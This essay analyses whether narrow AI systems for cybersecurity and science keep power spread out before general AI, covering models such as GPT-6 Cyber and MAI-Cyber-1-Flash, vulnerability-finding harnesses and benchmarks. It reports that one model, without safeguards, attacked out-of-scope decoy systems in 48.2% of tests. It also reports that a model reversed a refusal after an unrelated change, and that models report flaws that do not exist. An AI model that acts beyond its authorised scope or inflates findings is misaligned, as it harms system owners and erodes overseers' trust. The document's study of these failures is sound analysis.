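# Narrow AI for cybersecurity, science and defence before general AI, and its effect on the balance of power

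## What narrow AI is, and why it might affect who holds power

A narrow AI system performs strongly in one field and is of little use outside it. Chess programs are a familiar example. Another is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AI that can do everything people can, groups AlphaFold with chess programs, voice assistants and image-recognition software. General AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, would match or exceed skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, though people dispute the exact threshold. Developers train general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, for a wide range of tasks. These models fall somewhere between narrow and general AI, though people disagree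 about whether the best of them are already general AI.

Some narrow AI systems do work that matters greatly to governments, such as finding flaws in software or steering drones. Some people hope that if many states and companies have strong systems of this kind, anyone who gets far ahead in general AI might still be unable to dictate to the rest. The opposing view, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine, is that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. The two views cannot both be right, and part of the disagreement depends on what counts as narrow.

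### Three ways of being narrow

A decade ago almost every strong AI system was narrow because its developers had trained it on one thing. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), treats AlphaGo, which reached superhuman play at the board game Go in 2016, as the high point of that period. Large language models then moved the field towards general-purpose systems. Pruet and colleagues say the boundary is now blurring as general systems take over specialised jobs. A system in late 2026 may therefore be narrow because of its training data, because of further training on top of a general-purpose model, or only because of the software and permissions around it. Whom the owner depends on is determined by which of these makes the system narrow.

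AlphaFold is a domain-built model, which means that its developers trained it from the start on one field's data, namely protein sequences and known structures. It is therefore narrow, and cannot be prompted to do unrelated work such as reading source code. To build a similar model, a laboratory needs good data, computing power, people who know the subject and a way of telling good outputs from bad, but it doesn't need access to a leading language model. Fields with good narrow systems tend to have plenty of worked examples or a verifier, an automatic check that a model's output is correct. A crash can serve as the verifier for a claimed software flaw, and a machine-checked proof can do so for a theorem. A lesson that Pruet and colleagues draw from the AlphaGo years helps explain this pattern. They say that deep learning will solve any challenge where success is measurable, given enough computing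 power and data, though "any" is surely too strong.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a small set of customers on 5 November 2026, is narrow because of further training. It is a version of OpenAI's flagship general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, with extra training for authorised research into software vulnerabilities, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Such training can make a model better at the work, or it can make the model do work that the general version refuses. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4-Cyber seems to have differed mainly in refusing less, since OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* describes it as a variant trained to be "cyber-permissive". OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even where Astra does not refuse, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red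 customers* reports. On one test, though, Astra refused every task, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), so the gap on that test is not evidence of a difference in skill. All of these measurements are OpenAI's own.

GPT-6 Cyber can be called narrow because its distinctive strength is in one field and OpenAI gives customers access for work in that field. One could object that it is built on a general-purpose model, Astra, and has presumably kept much of Astra's general ability. Nobody could have made it without making Astra first. OpenAI described Astra's training run as its largest yet, with more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that run AI models), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A country with a GPT-6 Cyber account has much less control over that model than a country has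 over a protein model its own scientists built.

A general-purpose model can also do narrow work with no change to its parameters if someone puts it in a harness, which is software that splits a job into steps, gives the model tools, and checks and combines its results. OpenAI's researchers built one to find flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026) lists its five stages: find candidate flaws, reproduce them, judge whether an attacker could exploit them, write patches, and pass the results to human reviewers. In the run with GPT-6 Cyber, reproduction served as the verifier and cut 2,308 candidates to 1,724. OpenAI also put GPT-5.6 Sol, an older general-purpose model, in the same harness. This made Sol a narrow system, which it is not in a chat window, and ETV Bharat reports that it exploited 166 vulnerabilities.

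A harness, the software around a model, can greatly affect how well the model performs. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games, ran Astra at its maximum reasoning setting in two different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6% when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. The games have nothing to do with security, but anyone comparing two narrow systems also has to consider the software around them.

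Developers also narrow a model through permissions. Under a restricted-access programme, a developer gives a powerful model only to vetted users. OpenAI runs one called Daybreak, whose Red tier includes GPT-6 Cyber, and Anthropic runs one called Glasswing. The developer can withdraw this access, and its government might tell it to. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies.

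The awkward case is a system that only automates AI research. It works in one field, so by definition it is narrow. Its product, however, is better AI for every other field, including better successors to itself. The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues set it out, relies on exactly this: once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, progress no longer waits on human researchers, and even a small lead grows. A drone-guidance model that twenty countries own and an AI-research system that one company owns are both narrow, and they pull the distribution of power in opposite directions. Anyone who holds that narrow systems keep power spread out therefore has to say whether this one is included. It seems better to leave it out and to count it as part of the leader's lead. (It may not stay narrow in practice anyway. AI research takes programming, mathematics, experimental judgement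 and a fair amount of writing.)

In all these cases, the systems of interest are near-frontier, meaning that their performance is close to the best available anywhere on the tasks in question. This standard is relative, so a flaw-finding system can stop being near-frontier when someone else releases a better one. The leader is the actor with the most capable AI, a follower is any actor behind it, and the lag is the time a follower takes to reach a level of performance the leader has already reached.

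### Why "before general AI" has no agreed date

OpenAI's Charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) instead requires an AI to at least equal a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills, and measures this with the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. A system that outperformed humans at most paid work without supervision but stored long-term memories badly would meet OpenAI's definition but not the other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points to a similar unevenness, with strong knowledge and weak long-term memory, in the systems that researchers tested in 2024 and 2025, though newer models have since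 overtaken those systems.

The launch of Astra on 3 September 2026 made the question of whether AGI had arrived a public dispute. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given neither a definition nor enough evidence. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. ARC Prize, whose games had supplied the most quoted evidence, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals and the real world does not.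 By 20 November ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97% on the same test. These scores did not settle the dispute, because ARC Prize had never accepted a full score as proof of AGI.

The period before general AI ended in September 2026 if Brockman is right, but continues if Marcus is right. This disagreement matters less for questions of power than one might expect, because a follower worries mainly about how far ahead the leader is, and at what, and researchers can study that without agreeing on whether general AI has arrived.

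### Power, attack and defence

The balance of power is the distribution, among states and other actors, of the means to compel others and to resist them. Companies are among these actors because they build the AI systems, and because rivals may not distinguish them from their governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of how Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind after AlphaGo, its system for playing the board game Go. The study found that they consistently saw the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

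The offence-defence balance is how much attackers and defenders each gain from the same technology or spending. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) is testimony to a US Senate subcommittee from a vice president of the research institute RAND. Mitre imagines a company that can produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of people, and warns that this could upset the balance in cyberspace. Much of the contest in cyberspace concerns zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, and exploits, which are working demonstrations that an attacker can use a flaw to break into or control a system. It is not obvious which side would benefit, because defenders can use the same search that finds exploits to find bugs and report them. Much then depends on the exposure window, the time between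 a flaw becoming usable by attackers and the installation of the fix.

If every country obtained the same system for finding software flaws on the same day, the balance of power among them might hardly change. But if flaws were patched slowly, the offence-defence balance would shift towards attack, and every country would be easier to harm.

Patell and Guest, drawing on work by Coates, define a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others, across all levers of power, and to keep doing so indefinitely. A "splendid first cyber strike", Mitre's term for a sudden attack through flaws that only the attacker's AI could find, would be an enormous gain but could still fall short of this if the victim recovered or kept the means to hit back.

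### The claim in four steps

The hope that narrow systems keep power spread out comes down to this:

1. Narrow systems can do strategically important work.
2. Many actors can build or obtain them.
3. Holding them makes an actor harder to coerce.
4. This stays true as the leader moves further ahead.

Therefore, no single leader in general AI can dominate the rest. A simpler way to reach the same conclusion is to deny that AI will ever be so transformative, a position that Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine. The four steps are more interesting because they are compatible with general AI being very powerful.

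The claim that narrow systems can do important work is the easiest step to believe, though Pruet and colleagues expect general-purpose models to bring more change. They observe that broad technological advances have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons did. Yet one of their examples, the marine chronometer, did a single job. It let ships fix their longitude, and European navies could soon threaten places that had been safe from them. They also consider a scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Ten years later, navies would have a century's worth of progress in that field and might be able to track nuclear-armed submarines, which deter because they are hard to find.

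"Build or obtain" in the second step could mean that a state trained its own model on its own data, downloaded an open-weight model that lags the leader's best, or signed up to a restricted-access programme. The argument holds only if the state still has the system during a confrontation with the leader, which is when a foreign supplier is most likely to switch it off.

An actor can resist coercion by blocking the threatened attack or by being able to retaliate. A system that finds software flaws may help with either. A protein model does not directly help with blocking or retaliation, and whatever it adds to national strength comes slowly, through medicine and industry. A small state that patches its power grid faster than it used to is harder to coerce, but it may still give way. How much resistance is enough depends on how much harm the leader is willing to suffer. Patell and Guest note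 that a decisive advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a level the leader would accept, so a follower that can keep the harm above that level does not need to match the leader in anything else.

The argument depends most on the fourth step, and the other three could all be true today without it. The fourth step fails if general-purpose models overtake the followers' narrow systems at the tasks those systems were built for, or if automated AI research widens the gap faster than followers can close it. It is more likely to hold in fields where extra capability eventually stops helping much. For example, if a country's most important software had few flaws left to find, a much cleverer attacker would have little advantage. Whether real software ever reaches that state is an empirical question.

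## How narrow systems are built, and how they compare with general ones

Developers build narrow systems in four main ways. They can train a model from scratch for a particular domain, give a general-purpose model further training, distil a large model into a small one, or write a harness that sends easy work to a cheap model and hard work to an expensive one. Some products combine several of these methods. Whether general-purpose models overtake narrow systems at the narrow systems' own tasks depends partly on which methods developers use.

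### Training from scratch

The developer of a domain-built model first decides how to represent the field's data as numbers. A protein can be represented as a chain of amino acids with a position in space for every atom, and the weather as a grid of temperatures, pressures and winds. The developer then picks a type of network that suits this representation, trains it to predict one part of each example from the rest, and tests it on examples it has not seen. The resulting model makes one kind of prediction, often very quickly.

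The scarce inputs for a narrow system are data and people who understand that data. A network that handles one kind of data can be fairly small, so a university or a national weather service may be able to afford the computing, though it could never afford a leading language model. This approach fails when laboratories have never measured something or keep the measurements private, because money cannot quickly make up for decades of missing experiments. It also fails when the job turns out to need knowledge from outside the field, because the finished model cannot take that knowledge in.

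General-purpose models are much harder to beat where most of a field's data is text. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg published BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, trained on about half financial and half general text. The project used roughly 1.3 million GPU-hours. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4. On questions that needed several steps of arithmetic over company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%. This suggests that Bloomberg would have done better to specialise a strong general-purpose model, though the financial training may still have helped, since GPT-4 was almost certainly far larger.

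### Further training against a verifier

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already do some of the work. The developer prepares tasks that a machine can check, such as making a program with a known flaw crash in a sealed environment. The model attempts each task several times, and an automated verifier scores the attempts. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the better attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats over many tasks.

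In one common version, the software compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, with a success scoring 1 and a failure 0. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the software pushes the model towards each successful attempt with a weight of 0.75 and away from each failed one with a weight of 0.25. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

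This is why the quality of the starting model matters so much. A model that solves a task once in a thousand attempts has about a 94% chance of failing every attempt in a group of 64. A better starting model gets a useful training signal from far more tasks for the same money. Many companies and states can use this method because anyone can start from an open-weight model, but whoever has the best general-purpose model begins with an advantage that good training technique may not remove.

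The training tasks also take a lot of work to create. For one security model, Microsoft added tasks on preparing code repositories, scanning them for vulnerabilities, writing inputs that trigger the flaws, and patching them, according to its *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026). It had other AI models generate many of the programming tasks, because good examples from human experts are scarce and the training needed large numbers of tasks with checkable answers. So the expertise goes mostly into building environments where a program runs, breaks and can be repaired, and less into labelling examples by hand.

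Reinforcement learning fails when the verifier checks less than the developer wants. If the verifier checks only whether an exploit worked, a model can get full marks even if it broke into some other system on the way. OpenAI tests for this with ExploitGym Honeypot. IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd* explains that the test places the real target beside decoys, which are easily attacked services that the model has no permission to touch, such as a store of software packages. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went out of bounds in 48.2% of cases, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised version of Sol, left the decoys alone in 94.49% of tests, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 99.93%. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* attributes the improvement to training the newer model to stay within the scope that researchers set, so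 the fault seems correctable once a developer measures it.

### Distilling a large model into a small one

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The simplest method is to send the teacher many tasks, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the student to reproduce them. A developer who controls the teacher can do better by training the student to approximate the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) at each step. These probabilities carry more information than the single token the teacher chose.

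The resulting model costs much less to run and keeps a good part of the teacher's skill on the tasks it practised. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek found that training a small model this way can work better than training it directly by reinforcement learning. A model of 32 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning solved 47% of the problems from a US mathematics competition, while another of the same size, trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with the much larger R1 model, solved 72.6%.

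Distillation is cheap if the teacher model is available. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for Astra, so a million worked solutions of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $100,000, plus a smaller amount for the questions, which a medium-sized company could easily afford. But the student model learns only from the answers the teacher gives. At launch, Astra refused advanced security tasks, including writing demonstration exploits, so nobody could buy a million worked exploits from the public version. According to IT-Administrator, OpenAI reports that some groups are trying to rebuild its models by distillation. For its most permissive security models, OpenAI by default accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

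A student model also tends to inherit its teacher's limits. It can beat the teacher on a narrow task if the developer filters the teacher's answers well or adds reinforcement learning afterwards, but it is unlikely to do so through imitation alone. A follower that relies on distillation therefore needs a new teacher each time it wants to catch up.

### Dividing the work among several models

A harness can combine models without further training. Suppose that a large model costs 1 unit per task and a small one 0.05 units, and that the harness sends 90% of tasks to the small one. The average cost per task is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145 units, about 85% less than using the large model for every task. The savings can pay for scanning more code or scanning the same code more often.

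This is the easiest route for a small company to afford. It needs access to models and programmers who know the field, but not the data or computing for a training run. How well it works depends on deciding correctly which tasks are hard. One method is to try the small model first and pass its failures to the large one. This works well when a verifier can detect a failure, but in security it often can't. A crash confirms that a model has found a flaw, but no equally simple check confirms that code has none. If the small model overlooks a flaw, the harness may never send that code to the large model, and nobody will notice the mistake. Tests built on known flaws make this problem look smaller than it is, because every miss shows up in the score.

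If the harness rents its large model and the supplier withdraws it, the system loses its ability to do the hardest work first.

### Microsoft's small model and the system around it

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which Microsoft released on 27 July 2026, combines specialisation with routing. Microsoft started with its in-house model MAI-Thinking-1 and derived from it a programming model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, with a larger share of code in its training data. It then trained the programming model further in security, using reinforcement learning in environments that run real software. The training data came to more than 10 trillion tokens, most of it general material and code inherited from the earlier models. Microsoft dates the first use of this dataset to March 2026, about four months before the release.

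Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model has 137 billion parameters, of which 5 billion (under 4%) are active. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning its network contains many alternative blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. Each token therefore takes about as much arithmetic as in a 5-billion-parameter model. The machine still has to hold all 137 billion parameters in memory, which takes about 137 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The design makes the model cheap to run in a data centre, but it is still too large for an ordinary laptop.

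The model works inside MDASH, Microsoft's harness for finding and repairing software flaws. MDASH has more than 100 agents, which are AI models with tools and particular jobs, such as finding a flaw, confirming it or patching it. Suleyman and Gallot (2026) write in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that the small model can handle up to 90% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 takes the exceptionally hard ones. The combination costs half as much as Microsoft's previous best arrangement. This 50% saving is smaller than the 85% saving in the example above, probably because the previous arrangement gave some work to cheaper models, and because hard tasks use more tokens than easy ones.

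Microsoft reports that MDASH with the new small model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, scored 95.95% on CyberGym, a test with more than 1,500 tasks drawn from 188 software projects. GPT-5.4 did the hardest work, and the harness organised and checked the results, so the score does not measure the small model alone. MDASH already scored 88.4% before Microsoft replaced 80% of its models with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. The 7.55-point rise, which cut failures by almost two-thirds, is a better guide to what the small model added, though some of it may come from Microsoft tuning the model and the harness for each other.

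Microsoft also tested the small model outside MDASH, with a simple harness. It scored 31.4% on CVEBench, which involves exploiting flaws in web applications. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write working exploits, it scored zero in all three categories (operating-system kernels, ordinary programs and browsers). Refusals may explain some of these results, because Microsoft had trained the model to avoid offensive tasks and left that training in place. Either way, a customer with only the small model would have something far less capable than MDASH.

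Microsoft's score also depends on how it is counted. Suleyman and Gallot explain in a clarification that the 95.95% figure counts any crash, including one from a flaw other than the intended one. The score falls to 90.4% if at least one of the system's answers has to trigger a known flaw in the test, and to 86.3% under a July 2026 rule that allows only one answer. Their chart puts four rival models between 83.2% and 85.6%. If those models had to trigger the known flaw, 90.4% is the fair comparison, and Microsoft's lead roughly halves.

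The Data Summary lists the model's training sources as public and licensed text, web pages, some users' conversations with GitHub's programming assistant, and synthetic tasks. It does not list security telemetry, although Suleyman and Gallot call data Microsoft's "deepest advantage" and point to more than 100 trillion security signals a day from its products. Those signals may still have helped Microsoft design the synthetic tasks. Almost nobody could copy the model if it depended mainly on them, but based on the published description, another company with a good programming model and enough security engineers could attempt something similar.

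Such a company might lack the large model. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 to help prepare its training data, and GPT-5.4 for the hardest work in the finished system. If one of the richest companies in the world chose to rent a large model, most states would probably have to do the same or settle for an open-weight one.

### Specialised models against general-purpose ones

Microsoft's case shows that a specialised model can save money and improve a larger system. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test by OpenAI of whether a specialised system can also outperform a general one. OpenAI's researchers gave o1, a reasoning model, further training in programming and built a procedure that generated thousands of solutions to each problem and selected 50 to submit. This specialised system, o1-ioi, placed around the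 middle of the field at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The researchers later ran o3, a newer general-purpose model, on the same problems with the same submission limit but no contest-specific procedure, and it scored above the gold-medal threshold. The general model had learned, among other things, to write simple, slow programs to check its fast ones, so people no longer needed to design that step.

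The security models allow a similar comparison. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into an exploit that lets an attacker run code on the target. OpenAI has reported scores for three general-purpose models and the specialised version of each:

| Generation | General-purpose model | Specialised version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, tested by June 2026 | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.55 points |
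| GPT-5.6 | 30.3% | 32.1% | 1.8 points |
| GPT-6 | 42.4% | 48.5% | 6.1 points |

In the latest generation, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, 6.1 points more than its general-purpose parent, Astra. But Astra also beat the previous generation's specialist, GPT-5.6-Cyber, by 10.3 points. GPT-5.6-Cyber was ahead of every general-purpose model in the table for 24 days, from when OpenAI announced it on 10 August 2026 until Astra launched on 3 September. A company that specialised a GPT-5.6 model would have gained less than one that waited for Astra.

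These differences are reliable only if OpenAI ran all three models under the same conditions, which is uncertain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gives the two specialists' scores together, from the November launch, so those two are probably comparable. Astra's score comes from a September test, for which OpenAI switched off the production safeguards and lifted a six-hour time limit for Astra and Sol, though it says the limit makes little difference to models that fast. If OpenAI kept the limit for GPT-5.6-Cyber, or changed the test again before November, the gaps of 6.1 and 10.3 points could be somewhat too large or too small.

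The June scores are certainly on a different scale. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* put GPT-5.5-Cyber at 39.5%, well above the 32.1% that OpenAI later gave for its successor. Yet OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) states that the successor did better on ExploitGym. Both can be true only if the test changed, and OpenAI notes there that it had moved to a new version in more tightly isolated environments. The first row of the table therefore can't be compared with the other two. But its 13.55-point difference comes from one set of tests, so it still suggests that the benefit of specialising varies a great deal.

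Other tests also suggest that Astra was a large step beyond Sol, the previous general-purpose model. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' offensive security skills, evaluated Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on a test called FrontierCyber, while Sol solved 34. OpenAI also built a test from 20 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It chose flaws that had become known in the previous three months because models might have read about older ones in training. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed a limit on the number of steps. Neither test included a specialist model, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6-Cyber would have matched Astra.

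GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than its parent model, Sol, on some tests and worse on others. It scored higher on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding new zero-days and judging their severity. It scored lower on another internal test, which rewards both finding serious flaws and reporting them well. OpenAI thinks this was because it sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports. It also did worse under the standard limit of 300 turns on ExploitBench, which asks for a full exploit against Chrome's JavaScript engine with more of the engine's defences switched on. Sol used fewer tokens per solution there, though the gap in scores narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. Specialising may have made the model more persistent but less clear in its writing and less efficient with tokens, which would raise costs for a company paying by the token.

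Much of GPT-5.6-Cyber's benefit to customers was that it refused fewer requests. OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them and Sol completed 1.5%. Removing the filters around Sol raised its figure only to 2.0%, so nearly all of its refusals came from its training. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

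Sol scored only 1.8 points below GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitGym in OpenAI's laboratory, but it scored 93.5 points lower on willingness and would almost always have refused a customer who asked for an exploit. (Even the 1.8 points might partly reflect refusals, if Sol declined some of the test's tasks.) Refusals also limited the practical importance of Astra's win over the older specialist. Astra was more skilled, but OpenAI launched it with refusals for this kind of work, so an approved customer who wanted working exploits in September still had reason to use GPT-5.6-Cyber.

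Better evidence that GPT-6 Cyber is more skilled than its parent model, Astra, comes from a new test in which models search web applications for flaws without seeing the source code. GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws, and Astra found 32.0%. This fits OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber does better even on tasks that Astra does not refuse. An outside test of both models with refusals removed would be stronger evidence.

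Overall, the cyber results favour the actor with the best general-purpose model. Specialising adds skill, but the leader can also specialise, starting from a stronger model. A follower that specialises an older model may match the leader's general version for a while, as GPT-5.6-Cyber briefly did with OpenAI's own models. To stay close, the follower must obtain a better general-purpose model every few months and specialise it again. However, almost all the evidence comes from one company's models and one company's tests. Computer security may also suit general-purpose models unusually well, because code is text and their training data includes a great deal of it.

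### Where domain-built models keep an advantage

Language models are poorly suited to data that is not text or ordinary images. A global weather map with a point every quarter of a degree has about a million points. Even at one token per point, writing out a single temperature map with a language model would cost about $50 at Astra's prices, and a forecast needs many variables at many times. Better reasoning doesn't remove this cost, which comes from putting the data in a format made for language. A model built for weather processes the whole grid at once.

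The computation needed for each prediction matters in fields that make a huge number of them. A drug company may want to screen millions of molecules, and a drone has to recognise objects many times a second on a processor it can carry. In such cases a large model can be more accurate but need too much computation to be usable.

A cheap verifier can also favour a small specialist, because many cheap attempts may beat one expensive attempt. Suppose a small model solves a task in 2% of attempts and a large model in 60%, but the large model costs a hundred times as much per attempt. If the small model makes a hundred attempts for the same money, and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and the verifier picks out the one that did. This overestimates the small model's chances, since its attempts will often fail for the same reason. Repeated attempts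 also don't help when the chance of success is zero. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash solved nothing on ExploitGym, and if that was because it lacked the skill, a hundred attempts might do no better than one.

Cheap verifiers also help general-purpose models, though, because they make large-scale reinforcement learning possible. Astra's largest gains over Sol fit this pattern. It gained 12.1 points on ExploitGym, where a machine can check the result, and 42.2 on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work done through a computer's command line. It gained 0.4 points on LifeSciBench, a biology test, and 1.9 on OpenAI's internal medicinal chemistry test. There are other possible explanations, including how hard each test is. But checking a result in biology or chemistry often requires a laboratory experiment, which is slow and expensive, so general-purpose models may take longer to overtake specialists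 there than they have in security.

A general-purpose model may not need to outperform a specialist model if it can use one. OpenAI says Astra can work directly in specialised scientific software, and a model that can do this can run a protein predictor as a scientist does. If a country builds its own protein model, the leader in general AI can usually obtain an equivalent and connect it to a stronger general-purpose model. Obtaining an equivalent would be difficult only if the country had trained its model on data that nobody else holds.

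## Finding software flaws with AI

Benchmark makers have a list of the flaws in their test software, but nobody has one for real software, so a team has to decide where to look, which reported flaws to believe and when to stop. In May 2025 one person could still make all these decisions by hand. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 about 12,000 lines of the Linux kernel, and it found a previously unreported flaw, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*. Heelan had also tested several models on a flaw he already knew about, which o3 found in 8 of 100 runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none.

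At those rates, o3 would need 28 runs for a 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would need 76. Repeated runs help only if someone can pick out the few right answers from the many wrong ones, and much of the software that companies now build around these models is designed to do that.

### From code to report

A defensive pipeline has roughly six steps. The team chooses code to examine, usually code that handles data from outsiders. A model proposes a flaw. Another agent tries to reproduce it, for example by running the program in a sealed environment and watching for a crash. A person or a model then judges the flaw's severity, which depends on whether an attacker could reach it and what the attacker would gain. The pipeline merges duplicates, because one mistake can cause many symptoms. Finally, the team reports the remaining flaws to the software's maintainers,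 preferably with a patch.

Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of web applications, began by giving a model a whole repository (all of a project's code) and asking what was wrong with it. The model produced findings but covered very little of the code, according to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare estimates that in a repository of 100,000 lines, one session usefully examines perhaps 0.1%, or about 100 lines, before it fills the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. The software then condenses the earlier material to make room, and may discard findings that mattered.

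A single session also pursues one idea at a time. A human researcher looks for one kind of flaw in one feature, then repeats the search for other flaws and features, thousands of times across a codebase. Many agents can run these searches in parallel, which isn't possible in one long conversation.

Cloudflare therefore built an eight-stage harness and used it on its own code. The company ran Claude Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its repositories. Anthropic announced that model in April 2026 and supplied it only to selected partners.

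| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Recon | An agent reads the repository, describes its structure and the places where outside data enters, and lists the first tasks |
| Hunt | About fifty agents work at once, each looking for one class of flaw in one area and running test code to check its ideas |
| Validate | A separate agent, which cannot report flaws of its own, tries to disprove each finding |
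| Gapfill | The harness sends agents back to areas that earlier agents touched but did not cover well |
| Dedupe | The harness merges findings that have the same root cause |
| Trace | For a flaw in shared code, agents check each project that uses the code to see whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw |
| Feedback | Each reachable flaw becomes a new hunting task in the projects it affects |
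| Report | An agent writes up the flaw in a fixed format and submits it to a database |

Most of these stages narrow the model's task. A model does much better when given one function, one class of flaw and a note on what other agents have already covered than when given the whole project. Cloudflare also found that models reason better about whether code is faulty and whether an attacker can reach the fault when the harness separates the two questions. It considers tracing, which addresses the second question, the most important stage, because a fault that no attacker can reach is only an ordinary bug.

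The Validate stage deals with false alarms. Cloudflare found that a model asked to find flaws will report some whether or not the code has any, usually hedged with words like "potentially". Having a second agent challenge the first agent's findings removed far more false alarms than telling one agent to be careful. Projects in C and C++ produced more false alarms than projects in languages such as Rust, which rule out many memory errors before a program runs.

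False alarms waste time because a person usually has to dismiss them. The makers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, once paid outsiders who reported flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort blames the end of these payments on a flood of worthless reports.

Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same harness, and they found "a fair number" of the same flaws as Mythos Preview. They were worse at combining several minor flaws into one serious attack. They described interesting bugs well but stopped before establishing whether anyone could exploit them. Cloudflare gives no counts, so the size of the overlap is unclear. It also sells the kind of protective layer that it recommends.

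Mythos Preview had a less expected weakness: it refused requests inconsistently. It declined to examine one project, then agreed after Cloudflare made an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case, it confirmed several serious memory bugs but would not write a demonstration exploit. A team that relies on such a model may have gaps in its coverage caused by refusals rather than by a lack of skill.

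### Whether small models are enough

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It highlighted a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, free operating systems used on many servers and network devices. Mythos also wrote a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw without human help. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, which might suggest that serious flaw-finding now depended on access to it.

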